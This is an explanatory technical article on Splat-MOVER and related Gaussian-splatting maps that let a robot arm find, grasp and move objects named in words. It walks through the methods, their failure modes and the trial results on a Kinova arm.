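# Mac Schwager's Language-Grounded Gaussian Splatting for Open-Vocabulary Robot Manipulation

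## Background: 3D maps that a robot can search in words

In open-vocabulary robot manipulation, a robot picks up and moves objects that a person names in their own words, not from a fixed list. *Splat-MOVER* (Shorinwa, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that relies on a 3D map of the robot's workspace. When the user gives a command such as "Pick up the saucepan and move it to the burner", the software finds both things in the map and uses their positions to plan the arm's motion.

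Those words leave most of the job unspecified. The robot has to pick out the saucepan from the other cookware, locate it accurately enough for a gripper to close on it, and grip it in a sensible place, usually the handle. The full command in the paper also asks for the lid to be put on the saucepan. By that point the saucepan is on the burner, but the photographs taken before the task show it on the table, so a robot relying on them would put the lid on the table.

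Splat-MOVER combines a searchable map, an editor that moves objects within the map, and a module that chooses grasps. The whole system depends on the map. If the map is wrong, the arm will still carry out the motion planned from it.

### From photographs to Gaussians

The map uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a 3D scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians, fitted to photographs. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for computer graphics in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, to show a place from viewpoints that no camera had occupied. The method starts from ordinary photographs of a motionless scene. Structure-from-motion matches details across overlapping photographs and computes where each camera stood. This also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points, which supply the first Gaussians.

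Each Gaussian has a centre μ, a shape, an opacity and a colour. The shape comes from a 3×3 covariance matrix Σ, which sets how quickly the Gaussian fades with distance from its centre in each direction:

$$G(x) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}, \qquad \Sigma = R S S^T R^T$$

Here S stretches the ellipsoid along its three axes and R rotates it. Kerbl and colleagues store the stretch and the rotation separately because adjusting Σ directly can easily produce a matrix that corresponds to no ellipsoid. The colour may vary with viewing direction, so a steel pan can have a highlight visible only from one side.

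To render an image, the software projects every Gaussian onto the image plane, where it becomes a flat, soft-edged ellipse (the "splat"). It sorts the ellipses by depth and blends them from front to back. The colour C of one pixel is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the colour of the i-th Gaussian from the front and α<sub>i</sub> is its opacity multiplied by the height of its projected ellipse at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front. Suppose a red Gaussian with α = 0.6 lies in front of a white one with α = 0.5. Red supplies 0.6 of the pixel's colour. White supplies 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the last 0.2 comes from whatever lies behind them.

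At first, the rendered images look nothing like the photographs. The software measures the difference. Splat-MOVER uses a pixel-by-pixel colour error and a structural similarity score for this. Because every step of the rendering is differentiable, the software can also compute how a small change in each parameter would alter the difference. Gradient descent then shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. Between rounds, the method adds Gaussians and occasionally removes some. Kerbl and colleagues' scenes ended up with one to five million Gaussians and rendered in high definition at 30 frames per second or more.

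The error in this procedure compares pixels and has no term for the distance to a surface. The geometry usually comes out right because a misplaced surface looks wrong from some other camera. But where few photographs overlap, or where a surface is blank, quite different arrangements of Gaussians can reproduce the same images. Someone looking at the images might never notice the wrong geometry, but a robot that uses it to position its gripper may miss the object.

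### Why not a neural radiance field

Before Gaussian splatting, most robotics work of this type used neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, which Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in *NeRF* (2020). A NeRF stores a scene in the weights of a neural network. The network takes a position and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the software follows the camera ray through that pixel, queries the network at many points along it and accumulates the results. Each new scene needs its own network, which is again fitted to photographs by gradient descent.

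The two methods form an image in essentially the same way. If σ<sub>i</sub> is the density at a sample on the ray and δ<sub>i</sub> the distance to the next sample, then setting α<sub>i</sub> = 1 − exp(−σ<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>) turns the NeRF calculation into the blending formula above. One difference is training time. With Gaussian splatting, Kerbl and colleagues matched the image quality of the best NeRF of the time in 51 minutes, while that NeRF took up to 48 hours.

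Gaussian maps are also easier to edit than NeRFs, and manipulation makes this difference more important. No particular weights in a NeRF correspond to the saucepan, since the same weights affect the output at many places, so there is no simple way to shift the pan 30 centimetres to the left. In a Gaussian map the pan is a set of ellipsoids. Moving it means adding the same displacement to their centres, and rotating them if the pan turns. Shorinwa and colleagues chose Gaussian maps for this reason as well as for their speed. The drawback is memory use, since large scenes may need millions of separate primitives, as *From Fields to Splats* (2025) points out.

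### Attaching words to the map

So far the map holds shape and colour, and nothing in it connects any Gaussian with the word "saucepan". The connection comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image region or a phrase, so that related things lie close together. CLIP, a model trained on image and caption pairs, gives images and text embeddings in one shared space, typically with 512 to 1,024 numbers each. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

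$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture of a saucepan should score higher against "saucepan" than against "sponge", even if nobody ever trained a detector for saucepans.

However, CLIP works on flat images and normally produces one embedding for a whole image. *Distilled Feature Fields Enable Few-Shot Language-Guided Manipulation* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and Splat-MOVER both use MaskCLIP, a modified version that extracts an embedding for each patch of a photograph and keeps it comparable with text. A step called distillation then carries these patch embeddings into three dimensions by fitting the 3D map so that its rendered features match those a 2D model computes from the photographs.

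In a Gaussian map this takes little new machinery. Each Gaussian receives an extra list of numbers f<sub>i</sub>, and the renderer blends these lists with the same formula it uses for colour. The fit then reduces the squared difference between the rendered features F̂ and the 2D model's features F, summed over camera rays r:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \sum_{r} \lVert \hat{F}(r) - F(r) \rVert^2$$

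Shen and colleagues used this loss with a NeRF, and Splat-MOVER applies a variant of it to Gaussians. After the fit, a program can embed a phrase with CLIP, compare it with the features anywhere in the map, and colour the scene by similarity.

Shorinwa and colleagues call CLIP's image embeddings "ground-truth" features, a standard term in machine learning but slightly misleading here because the 3D map is fitted to another model's output. Combining many views tends to even out mistakes that vary between photographs. But if CLIP confuses two objects from every angle, a perfect fit will reproduce the confusion in 3D.

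### Two earlier systems

The Stanford group tested Splat-MOVER against two systems from 2023, both of which use NeRFs.

Rashid, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Language Embedded Radiance Fields for Zero-Shot Task-Oriented Grasping*, built LERF-TOGO at the University of California, Berkeley. The system takes the names of an object and one of its parts, for instance "sunglasses; ear hooks". A camera on the robot's wrist sweeps around the table and takes about 60 pictures, from which the system fits a NeRF with CLIP features at several physical scales. It finds the point that best matches the object's name and grows a region from it, adding neighbouring points with similar visual features until the region covers the whole object. It then searches for the part inside that region only. The search has two steps because CLIP is more sensitive to individual words than to grammar, so it gives very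 similar responses to "mug" and "mug handle".

GraspNet, an existing neural network, proposes grasps from the geometry. LERF-TOGO ranks them with a score that gives 95% of the weight to the match with the named part and 5% to GraspNet's confidence. Over 49 prompts, the chosen grasp was on the correct object 96% of the time and on the correct part 82% of the time, and the robot lifted the object in 69% of trials. When grasps on the object were ranked by GraspNet's confidence alone, the top grasp was on the correct part only 18% of the time.

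When a language model chose the part to grasp instead of a person, the share of grasps on a suitable part dropped to 71%. Rashid and colleagues attributed the drop to sensitivity to wording: "body" and "base" could send the gripper to different places. The system also sometimes mistook a teapot's spout for its handle. It scanned each scene only once, and the experimenters then removed objects one by one without updating the map. This does little harm when objects are only removed, but it would not work if the robot had to move a saucepan and then put the lid on it.

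F3RM, which Shen and colleagues built at MIT, learns from demonstrations where to hold objects. A person in virtual reality places a gripper on part of an object, such as the handle of a mug, and the system records the map's features at a cloud of points around the gripper. It averages these features over two demonstrations to get one long vector that represents the task. In a new scene, it tries many gripper positions and rotations and adjusts them to bring the surrounding features as close as possible to the stored vector. When the user types a request, it first retrieves the demonstrations whose features best match the CLIP embedding of that text. For example, a request for a bowl retrieves the demonstration of picking up a mug by its lip, which is also a reasonable way to pick up a bowl.

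F3RM still requires someone to record demonstrations. Splat-MOVER doesn't require anyone to record demonstrations or name parts. It gives each Gaussian a grasp affordance, a score for how suitable a part of an object is for grasping, using a model trained on videos of people handling things in kitchens. When Shorinwa and colleagues compared Splat-MOVER with F3RM, they ran their own version of F3RM with GraspNet in place of the demonstrations, so their trials provide little evidence about how well F3RM learns from demonstrations.

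### Smart maps and smart policies

All three systems are what Shorinwa and colleagues call "smart maps". They store knowledge from large vision and language models in a 3D representation, and a conventional planner without that knowledge computes a path for the arm. The alternative is a "smart policy", a network that turns camera images directly into robot actions. Most current examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as OpenVLA and Octo (both 2024), which also take an instruction as input.

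A policy that receives camera images while it acts can respond if someone nudges the saucepan, because the next image shows the new position. Splat-MOVER needs no camera during execution, so it cannot detect the nudge, but its map covers the whole workspace, including objects outside any single camera view. By contrast, Shorinwa and colleagues observe that the target and the goal are always in the frame in the data used to fine-tune camera-based policies.

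Fine-tuning OpenVLA takes computing time for each task, whereas mapping takes it for each new scene. The fine-tuning took between 5 and 15 hours per task on eight data-centre GPUs, on top of very compute-intensive pre-training. Shorinwa and colleagues compare this with 25 minutes for their map on one desktop graphics card. That figure leaves out about 20 minutes for computing affordances and 12 for working out the camera positions, though a camera on the robot's wrist would make the position step unnecessary.

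The paper does not test the approaches against each other because its authors judged their data and training too different for a fair comparison. They expect a combination, which they did not build, to beat either approach alone, with the map supplying global context and a policy correcting the motion as it happens.

### Schwager, Shorinwa and the lab

Mac Schwager is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford and directs the Multi-Robot Systems Lab. Ola Shorinwa did his doctoral work there on distributed optimization, in which robots split the computation for a shared problem, and has since moved to Princeton University. He and Johnathan Tucker contributed equally to Splat-MOVER, which has eight authors from two Stanford departments.

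Schwager's lab usually works on drones, cars and teams of robots, and his account of his aims helps explain its work on manipulation. On Stanford Engineering's podcast episode *Mac Schwager* in January 2023, he called safety the "exclamation point at the end of all my research". He said that deep networks "fail spectacularly and unpredictably", and told of a fleet of autonomous cars that kept stopping on an empty country road because a lawyers' billboard had a picture of a stop sign. He wanted to "put a box around" such networks, chiefly by detecting when an input is unlike their training data. He described one method, which is to train about five networks for the same task and treat disagreement among their outputs as a warning.

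By March 2025 he was applying similar aims to 3D scene models. The abstract of his talk at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, *Perception-Rich Robot Autonomy with Neural Environment Models* (2025), describes building new robot abilities on NeRFs and Gaussian splats "while preserving safety, modularity, and interpretability". Splat-MOVER is interpretable because an operator can see which Gaussians the software has identified as the saucepan before the arm moves, and modular because the operator can replace the planner without changing the map.

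The paper covers safety less fully. The planner checks for collisions against the map's own geometry, but the paper describes no equivalent of the five voting networks to signal that the map may be wrong. Other projects on the lab's list address safety, including CATNIPS, which computes the probability of a collision in a NeRF, and SAFER-Splat, a safety filter that runs while a robot is still building its Gaussian map.

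## Finding an object from a phrase, and finding the wrong one

Splat-MOVER's map, ASK-Splat, gets its language features from about 300 frames of a smartphone video. Each MaskCLIP embedding covers a patch of many pixels, so a patch that includes the thin handle of a saucepan also includes some of the table behind it. The software interpolates between patches to get a value for every pixel, but this cannot restore detail that the patches have lost.

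### Compressing the features

Storing a full CLIP embedding of 1,024 numbers on each of a million Gaussians takes 4.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Training takes about 16 gigabytes of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, because it also stores a gradient and, with the usual Adam optimizer, two running averages for every number. Shorinwa and colleagues instead store three numbers per Gaussian, which take 12 megabytes, or about 48 during training. Rendering is also faster, since the blending formula runs on 3 channels instead of 1,024.

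An autoencoder does the compression. This is a pair of small neural networks: the encoder E turns an embedding into three numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from them. The fit then adjusts the three-number codes on the Gaussians until the rendered codes f̂<sub>i</sub> match the encoded MaskCLIP features F<sub>i</sub> of each of the n photographs:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \kappa_s \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{f}_i - E(F_i) \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - \cos(\hat{f}_i, E(F_i))\bigr)$$

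The squared error, weighted by κ<sub>s</sub>, penalises any difference between the codes, while the cosine term penalises only a difference in direction. The autoencoder's own loss uses the same two terms to compare the rebuilt embedding with the original. The cosine term is clearly useful there because a text search also compares directions. Shorinwa and colleagues got better localized features when they fitted the codes after the shapes and colours rather than at the same time.

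Three numbers can't hold everything that CLIP encodes, but they can be enough for one room because the autoencoder trains only on photographs of that room and has to separate only the things in it. Longer codes generally give a more expressive map, as the Splat-MOVER team acknowledges, but they use more memory and reduce speed.

*ActiveLang* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much poor compression can reduce a map's accuracy. Its system compresses 768 numbers to 15 while a simulated robot explores. One component stores typical features, gives them equal weight in training, and penalises the encoder for assigning similar codes to unlike things. Without this component, mean intersection over union (mIoU) on the 3D map fell from 27.3% to 21.1%. mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes.

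### What the relevancy score tests

When it searches the map, the software doesn't rely on the raw similarity between the user's phrase and each point. It computes a relevancy score, which also takes in a set of comparison phrases, or "negative queries", typically vague words such as "object", "things" and "stuff". With f for the feature at a point, q for the query and n<sub>i</sub> for the comparison phrases, the score is

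$$s = \min_i \frac{e^{\cos(f,q)}}{e^{\cos(f,q)} + e^{\cos(f,n_i)}}$$

Each fraction is a pairwise softmax, which turns two similarities into a share between 0 and 1. Because the score is the minimum of these fractions, only the comparison phrase most similar to the point affects it. Splat-MOVER generally selects points that score above 0.5.

Suppose a point has a similarity of 0.27 to "saucepan" and 0.22 to the closest comparison phrase. Its score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.05</sup>), or about 0.51, so the software selects it. If the two similarities were swapped, the score would be about 0.49. Any lead puts a point over the threshold, and even a lead of 0.2 raises the score only to 0.55.

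So a point can pass the threshold when "saucepan" describes it better than "object" or "stuff" does, even if there is no saucepan in the room. Shorinwa and colleagues mention that a search for "apple" responds most strongly at the apple but also somewhat at a pear and an orange. If someone removes the apple before the scan, either the pear or the orange may score above 0.5.

An operator could add "pear" as a comparison phrase, but would have to know beforehand what the map is likely to confuse. Shorinwa and colleagues also say that in practice a query works without comparison phrases. Without them, the softmax has nothing to compare, so the software needs some other cutoff.

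### FAST-Splat: returning a label with the object

*FAST-Splat* (Shorinwa, Sun and Schwager, 2024) addresses this problem. In its example, a user searches a map of a kitchen for "tea". There is no tea, but existing methods highlight the coffee machine without naming it, so the user may well conclude that the tea is there. FAST-Splat also highlights the coffee machine, but labels it "coffee machine".

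The labels come from the object detectors YOLO, which has a fixed list of classes, and GroundingDINO, which accepts free-form names. The detectors draw boxes around the objects in each photograph, and SAM-2, a segmentation model, turns each box into an outline, so that most pixels get a label. The software collects the labels in a table and marks the remaining pixels "undetected", a label that counts for less in training.

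Each Gaussian again carries three numbers, but no autoencoder is involved. A single matrix W (with an offset) converts the rendered code at a pixel into one value z<sub>j</sub> for each of the N labels in the table, and a softmax turns these values into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a pixel with the correct label c is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

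This is near zero when the map gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

When a user types a phrase, the software computes relevancy scores between the phrase and the labels in the table. It is now comparing text with text, such as "tea" with "coffee machine" or "kettle". It then highlights the regions whose labels pass the threshold.

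The comparison systems were LangSplat and Feature-3DGS, which both distil features from 2D models into Gaussian maps. 3D-OVS and LERF are public sets of scenes, and the kitchen is a home kitchen that the researchers filmed themselves.

| | FAST-Splat | LangSplat | Feature-3DGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, 3D-OVS (two scenes) | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.661 |
| mIoU, LERF (three scenes) | 0.602 | 0.536 | 0.582 |
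| Training time, kitchen (minutes) | 13 | 187 | 88 |
| Rendering, kitchen (frames per second) | 115 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Graphics memory, kitchen (gigabytes) | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. On LERF, FAST-Splat leads Feature-3DGS by only two points, and Feature-3DGS did better in one of the three scenes. The speed-up figures depend on the version of the paper. In the original abstract, rendering was 18 to 75 times faster and training 4 to 6 times faster. In the latest version, which Shorinwa and colleagues posted in March 2025, rendering is 18 to 51 times faster than with the better competitor, and training is about 6 to 8 times faster.

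Shorinwa and colleagues illustrated the disambiguation with examples in which "cooking pot" returns a kettle, "cup" a vase, and "fruit" a potted plant. A search for "fork" in a scene with no fork returns a spoon and, as a weaker match, a knife. They don't report how often the label was right or how often a search for a missing object returned nothing, and they did no robot experiments. The label is still useful because a robot's software could compare "potted plant" with "fruit" and ask the user before moving, which it can't do with an unnamed highlighted region.

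The label is only as accurate as the detector, though. When the researchers used only the detector with fixed classes, mIoU dropped from 0.923 to 0.105 on 3D-OVS and from 0.602 to 0.295 on LERF. In one scene, this version failed to tell a toy sheep from a teddy bear. If the detector labels a saucepan "bowl", a search for "saucepan" may return "bowl", and the user can see the mismatch. But the user gets no warning if the detector labels a bowl "saucepan", because the search returns an exact match.

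A 3D label may also be wrong because the software transferred a correct 2D label to the wrong Gaussians. *Post-Training Semantic Lifting for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) proposes an error analysis that separates these transfer errors from the detector's mistakes.

### Estimating when the features are unreliable

As future work, Shorinwa and colleagues want to estimate the uncertainty of the embeddings and "ultimately provide safety and performance guarantees" for the map. They mention but do not apply conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to decide how many candidate labels to return, so that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For "tea" it might return several labels, and a large set would warn that the match is uncertain. The rate holds only if new scenes resemble the examples used for calibration.

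ActiveLang goes part of the way. Each Gaussian carries an uncertainty value as well as its language code, and the map renders both. For a pixel with rendered code f̂, target code f*, rendered uncertainty u and code length d = 15, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2d}\,e^{-u}\,\lVert f^* - \hat{f} \rVert^2 + \frac{u}{2}$$

Raising u reduces the penalty for a mismatch but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when e<sup>u</sup> equals the squared mismatch divided by d, so u comes to measure how badly the map fits the 2D features at that place. The robot uses this value, along with travel distance and unseen area, to decide where to look next.

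Chen and colleagues found that using uncertainty to choose views helped only slightly. Without it, mIoU fell from 40.9% to 39.9% in rendered images and from 27.3% to 27.1% in 3D. They offer no safety guarantee. The value u also captures less than a robot needs. It rises when photographs from different sides give conflicting features, but it can stay low when CLIP makes the same mistake from every side. And since u does not depend on the query, it cannot be used to detect that "tea" is a poor description of a coffee machine.

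More recent benchmarks do test for missing objects. *ZeroSplat* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in which a phrase may refer to several objects, one object or none. If it refers to none, the correct answer is an empty selection. The paper introduces two benchmarks for this task, GR-LERF and GR-ScanNet, which the later *SplatScout* (2026) also uses.

ZeroSplat stores no language features on the Gaussians. Given the phrase and selected photographs, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, draws boxes around the target. A segmentation model outlines candidate objects, and the initial selection includes each Gaussian that contributes more to pixels inside the outlines than outside. Later steps remove Gaussians that mostly fall outside the boxes. Rejecting a request for a missing object therefore depends largely on the vision-language model detecting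 that the object is missing.

### Better geometry and the choice of cutoff

Perhaps CLIP's features are weak in 3D because the model learned from 2D images. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) tested a version of this idea at Princeton, without Schwager, in *Geometry Meets Vision*. They compared DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, with VGGT, which learns by reconstructing 3D scenes. They fitted Gaussian maps and NeRFs to nine scenes, and distilled CLIP features into them along with features from one of the other models. The two sets of features shared part of their encoding, so the extra model could affect how well the map captured CLIP's features.

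VGGT's features contained more geometric detail. In the Gaussian maps they showed more of the edges visible in the photographs, while in the NeRFs the models were about equal. But the extra detail did not help with finding objects from a phrase. There was no significant difference between the models on that test, and VGGT's results were, if anything, slightly worse. In a third test, the software had to work out where in the map a picture had been taken. Although this is a spatial task, VGGT gave the least accurate first estimates and DINOv2 the most accurate.

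Mei and colleagues avoided mIoU when scoring the search because it requires a cutoff for every rendered image, and they say the best cutoffs are "generally view-dependent". They compared the continuous relevancy images with the correct outlines instead. View dependence in the best cutoff matters for Splat-MOVER because it counts against treating 0.5 as a natural boundary. A cutoff that outlines a saucepan well from the front may lose the handle from the side, or include some of the table. Mei and colleagues do not report how much the best cutoff varies, so it is hard to say how much harm a fixed one does.

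### Accuracy at 3D points

Wrong features on the Gaussians can still produce a correct image, as misplaced geometry can, because each rendered value is a blend. Suppose two Gaussians contribute 60% and 40% of a pixel, and one number in the pixel's code should be 0.5. Both Gaussians could store 0.5, or they could store 0.7 and 0.2, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Other views rule out many such combinations, but not necessarily all. *Dr. Splat* (2025) illustrates this discrepancy between rendered and stored features, and attaches embeddings directly to the Gaussians instead of learning them through rendering.

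Cen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Tackling View-Dependent Semantics in 3D Language Gaussian Splatting*. LangSplat's mIoU on LERF scenes was 51.4% when it searched rendered feature images, but 31.1% when they used its features to select Gaussians directly and then rendered the selection for scoring. LEGaussians, a similar system, fell from 46.9% to 25.2%.

The researchers attribute this to objects looking like different things from different sides. A passport's title is visible from the front, but CLIP has little to recognise from the back or the edge. In four scenes, the features from two views of the same object were often less similar than those from views of two different objects. The researchers also used the feature from each 2D view to retrieve the object's Gaussians, with a similarity cutoff of 0.75. About half of the features retrieved only part of the object.

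Their own system, LaGa, first groups the Gaussians into objects, using outlines that change less with the viewpoint than CLIP's features do. It then keeps several embeddings for each object, so the front of the passport can match a query even if the back does not. This raised mIoU to 64.0% with direct selection. LaGa still inherits CLIP's difficulty with phrases, and a search for "pirate hat on the rubber duck" tends to match the nouns separately. Splat-MOVER has the same problem, and its designers suggest adding an object's colour or other properties to the phrase.

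ScanNet, a set of scanned rooms, allows a stricter test because it has a correct label for each 3D point. With ten classes, LangSplat scored 8.4% and LaGa 42.6%. The usual protocol, which *SplatScout* describes, fixes one Gaussian at each scanned point, so misplaced Gaussians can't lower the score. In a robot's map, they would add to the error.

Scores do not always drop from 2D to 3D. Chen and colleagues tested ActiveLang and LangSplat in both, using the ten most frequent categories in each scene as queries. On new views of the Replica scenes, ActiveLang scored 43.7% in rendered images and 30.9% in 3D. On ScanNet++, it scored 20.1% in rendered images and 21.5% in 3D. LangSplat also did better in 3D there, at 12.2% against 9.1%, though both scores are low.

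Shorinwa and colleagues show example images of the objects ASK-Splat finds but give no such score, in 2D or in 3D. Splat-MOVER selects Gaussians directly, so the 3D results are more relevant to it than the 2D ones, although they come from other systems. A gripper may also succeed when only part of a saucepan is selected, if that part includes the handle.

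## Editing the map and choosing a grasp: the robot trials

In Splat-MOVER's Cooking task, the robot puts a saucepan on an electric burner, then puts a piece of fruit in the saucepan. A search for "saucepan" returns a rough set of Gaussians. The software still has to complete that set, choose where to grip the pan, and record the pan's new position so that the arm doesn't drop the fruit where the pan used to be. The SEE-Splat module selects and moves objects in the map, and the Grasp-Splat module chooses the grip.

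### Selecting the whole saucepan

SEE-Splat first selects the Gaussians whose relevancy scores for "saucepan" pass the threshold. This can miss parts of the pan that score too low, such as a thin handle or a spot with a reflection. If SEE-Splat moved only the selected Gaussians, the missed parts would stay behind, floating above the table.

To fill the gaps, SEE-Splat searches for neighbours in a space with seven dimensions: three for a Gaussian's position, three for its colour and one for its semantic score. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the squared distance between Gaussians a and b would be

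$$d_{ab}^2 = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2 + \lVert c_a - c_b \rVert^2 + (s_a - s_b)^2$$

where μ is the position, c the colour and s the score. A Gaussian on the handle can therefore join the selection despite a low score, if it is close to selected Gaussians and has a similar colour. The table beside the pan is just as close, but its colour usually differs. A black pan on a black hob would be harder to separate.

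The result also depends on the units used for position. A 5-centimetre gap adds 0.0025 to the squared distance if positions are in metres, but 25 if they are in centimetres. A colour difference of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale adds 0.09 in both cases.

### Where the affordance scores come from

The scores for where to hold an object come from the Vision-Robotics Bridge (VRB), a model trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of videos of people working in kitchens. Given a picture, VRB predicts where a hand would touch an object and which way the hand would then move. Shorinwa and colleagues convert the contact points into a heatmap with a score for every pixel. They leave out the directions, which they found noisy and not very informative.

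Distillation then works as it does for the language features, with one affordance score stored on each Gaussian. Training adjusts the scores until the rendered heatmaps resemble VRB's. Where VRB's scores for the same part of an object differ between photographs, the map ends up with a score in between. If VRB scores a handle at 0.8 in half the photographs and 0.4 in the other half, a squared-error fit would give it a score of about 0.6.

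The team checked the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The average was 0.681 in the Meal scene, which contains plates, cups and cutlery. It was 0.648 in the Cleaning scene, 0.647 in the Kitchen scene and 0.614 in a scene of random items such as scissors and chess pieces. The Workshop scene, with a power drill and a scraper, had the lowest average, 0.592.

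Shorinwa and colleagues expected this, since VRB's kitchen videos contain no power drills. But the trend is weak, because the Meal and Workshop averages differ by 0.089, while the reported spread within a single scene ranges from 0.072 to 0.130. SSIM also measures only how closely the map matches VRB's predictions, so a map that perfectly copied a bad prediction would score 1. Unfamiliar objects could still lower the score if VRB's predictions for them changed from photograph to photograph, because one set of 3D scores can't match conflicting heatmaps.

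### Choosing a grip and planning the motion

Grasp-Splat passes the saucepan's geometry to GraspNet, which also proposes grasps for LERF-TOGO. Each proposal gives a position and an orientation for the gripper. GraspNet's ranking doesn't depend on what the object is, so its top-ranked grasp may be on the rim of the pan. Grasp-Splat re-ranks the proposals by the affordance scores in the map, which moves those on the handle towards the top. The user doesn't have to type "handle", as they would with LERF-TOGO.

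The affordance score depends on where the gripper holds the object, not on the gripper's angle. Two grasps at the same point on the handle get the same score, even if one closes the fingers across the handle and the other approaches along it. GraspNet's analysis should exclude grasps that can't close on the handle, but a grasp firm enough to lift the pan can still hold it at an angle that makes it hard to set down level. Shorinwa and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to include orientation in the score.

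MoveIt, a standard motion-planning package, then searches for a path for the arm. It uses a rapidly-exploring random tree, which branches out from the arm's current position through randomly sampled positions until a branch reaches the goal. MoveIt checks for collisions using a point cloud and a mesh extracted from the map, so an error in the map's geometry can affect both the grip and the path. The team does not claim that this off-the-shelf planner is "the best option, or even a good option".

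### Moving the saucepan in the map

SEE-Splat applies the planned motion of the pan to its Gaussians. For a rotation Q and a displacement t, each centre and covariance matrix becomes

$$\mu' = Q\mu + t, \qquad \Sigma' = Q\,\Sigma\,Q^T$$

The second equation rotates the ellipsoids with the pan. Without it, a long, thin Gaussian on the handle would keep pointing in its old direction. The motion can be a function of time, so before the arm starts, an operator can watch on a screen as the pan travels to the burner.

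Moving the pan exposes part of the table that no photograph showed. The map has no reliable Gaussians there, so SEE-Splat fills the hole. The filled surface is an estimate, which is harmless if the table is flat and empty there but could be wrong if the pan was covering something.

For the second stage, the software finds the fruit and works out where to put it. It can place an object "on", "next to" or "inside" the first one. It calculates the target from the first object's geometry, here the inside of the saucepan in its new position. It takes that position from the plan and doesn't confirm it with a new photograph. If the real pan is 3 centimetres to the left of its Gaussians, the arm will release the fruit 3 centimetres too far to the right.

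The more recent *Forecast-aware Gaussian Splatting* (Jia and Xu, 2026) uses the same kind of edit to choose between possible outcomes. It moves an object's Gaussians to many candidate positions around the target, discards candidates with serious collisions, and ranks the rest by how well they satisfy the instruction and how stable they look. In 25 trials per task, the robot put a cutter in a box 21 times, an apple in a bowl 23 times and a sponge on a tray 16 times. When a person picked from the same candidates, the counts rose to 23, 24 and 19, so the ranking caused some of the failures.

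When Jia and Xu fitted the map without depth data, success fell to 0, 3 and 0 out of 25. Splat-MOVER also fits its map without depth data, but it uses about 300 video frames, so its geometry may not be as poor. Still, the result shows that pick-and-place can fail almost completely when a map's geometry is bad.

### Preparation time

The Splat-MOVER abstract describes training "in real-time" during a brief scan before the robot starts work. By the appendix's figures, the wait is about 57 minutes: 25 for training, 20 for affordances and 12 for camera positions. VRB doesn't need the camera positions to process the photographs, so the affordance and camera-position steps could in principle overlap, cutting the wait to about 45 minutes. "Real-time" better describes SEE-Splat and Grasp-Splat, which run later, during the task.

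Other systems get a usable map much faster by starting with better geometry or mapping less. *ReMoSPLAT* (2025) starts from a depth camera's point cloud, which already has the correct physical scale, and trains in under 40 seconds on a desktop graphics card. *Embodied Multimodal Grounding for Open-Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation via Semantic 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Ou, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps only the area around the target, using four pictures from a camera on a four-legged robot's arm. In heavy clutter, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials with four pictures and 52% with one.

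### Results on the Kinova arm

Shorinwa and colleagues tested Splat-MOVER on a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, a reach of about 90 centimetres and a two-fingered gripper. There were four tasks:

- Cooking: saucepan onto a burner, then fruit into the saucepan.
- Chopping: knife (in its guard) onto a chopping board, then fruit next to the knife.
- Cleaning: cleaning spray into a bin, then a sponge next to the spray.
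- Workshop: power drill onto a work mat, then a wooden block next to the drill.

They compared it with LERF-TOGO and with F3RM*, their own implementation of F3RM. F3RM* uses GraspNet's grasp proposals because the team could not collect the virtual-reality demonstrations that the original needs. Each system had 20 trials per object.

All figures in the table are percentages. The grasp rate is also the pick rate for the first stage. "In region" is the share of grasps on the part of the object that the team considered suitable. Place rates count only the trials in which the robot picked up the object.

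| First object | System | Grasp | In region | Place, stage 1 | Pick, stage 2 | Place, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saucepan | Splat-MOVER | 100 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| | LERF-TOGO | 40 | 5 | – | – | – |
| | F3RM* | 30 | 30 | 0 | – | – |
| Knife | Splat-MOVER | 85 | 85 | 82 | 65 | 100 |
| | LERF-TOGO | 35 | 35 | – | – | – |
| | F3RM* | 60 | 60 | 92 | – | – |
| Cleaning spray | Splat-MOVER | 90 | 90 | 83 | 70 | 100 |
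| | LERF-TOGO | 25 | 15 | – | – | – |
| | F3RM* | 75 | 40 | 7 | – | – |
| Power drill | Splat-MOVER | 95 | 95 | 95 | 85 | 88 |
| | LERF-TOGO | 100 | 0 | – | – | – |
| | F3RM* | 70 | 70 | 7 | – | – |

LERF-TOGO has no place rates because its public code does not let users specify a destination. Neither comparison system can edit its map, so the team did not test them on a second stage.

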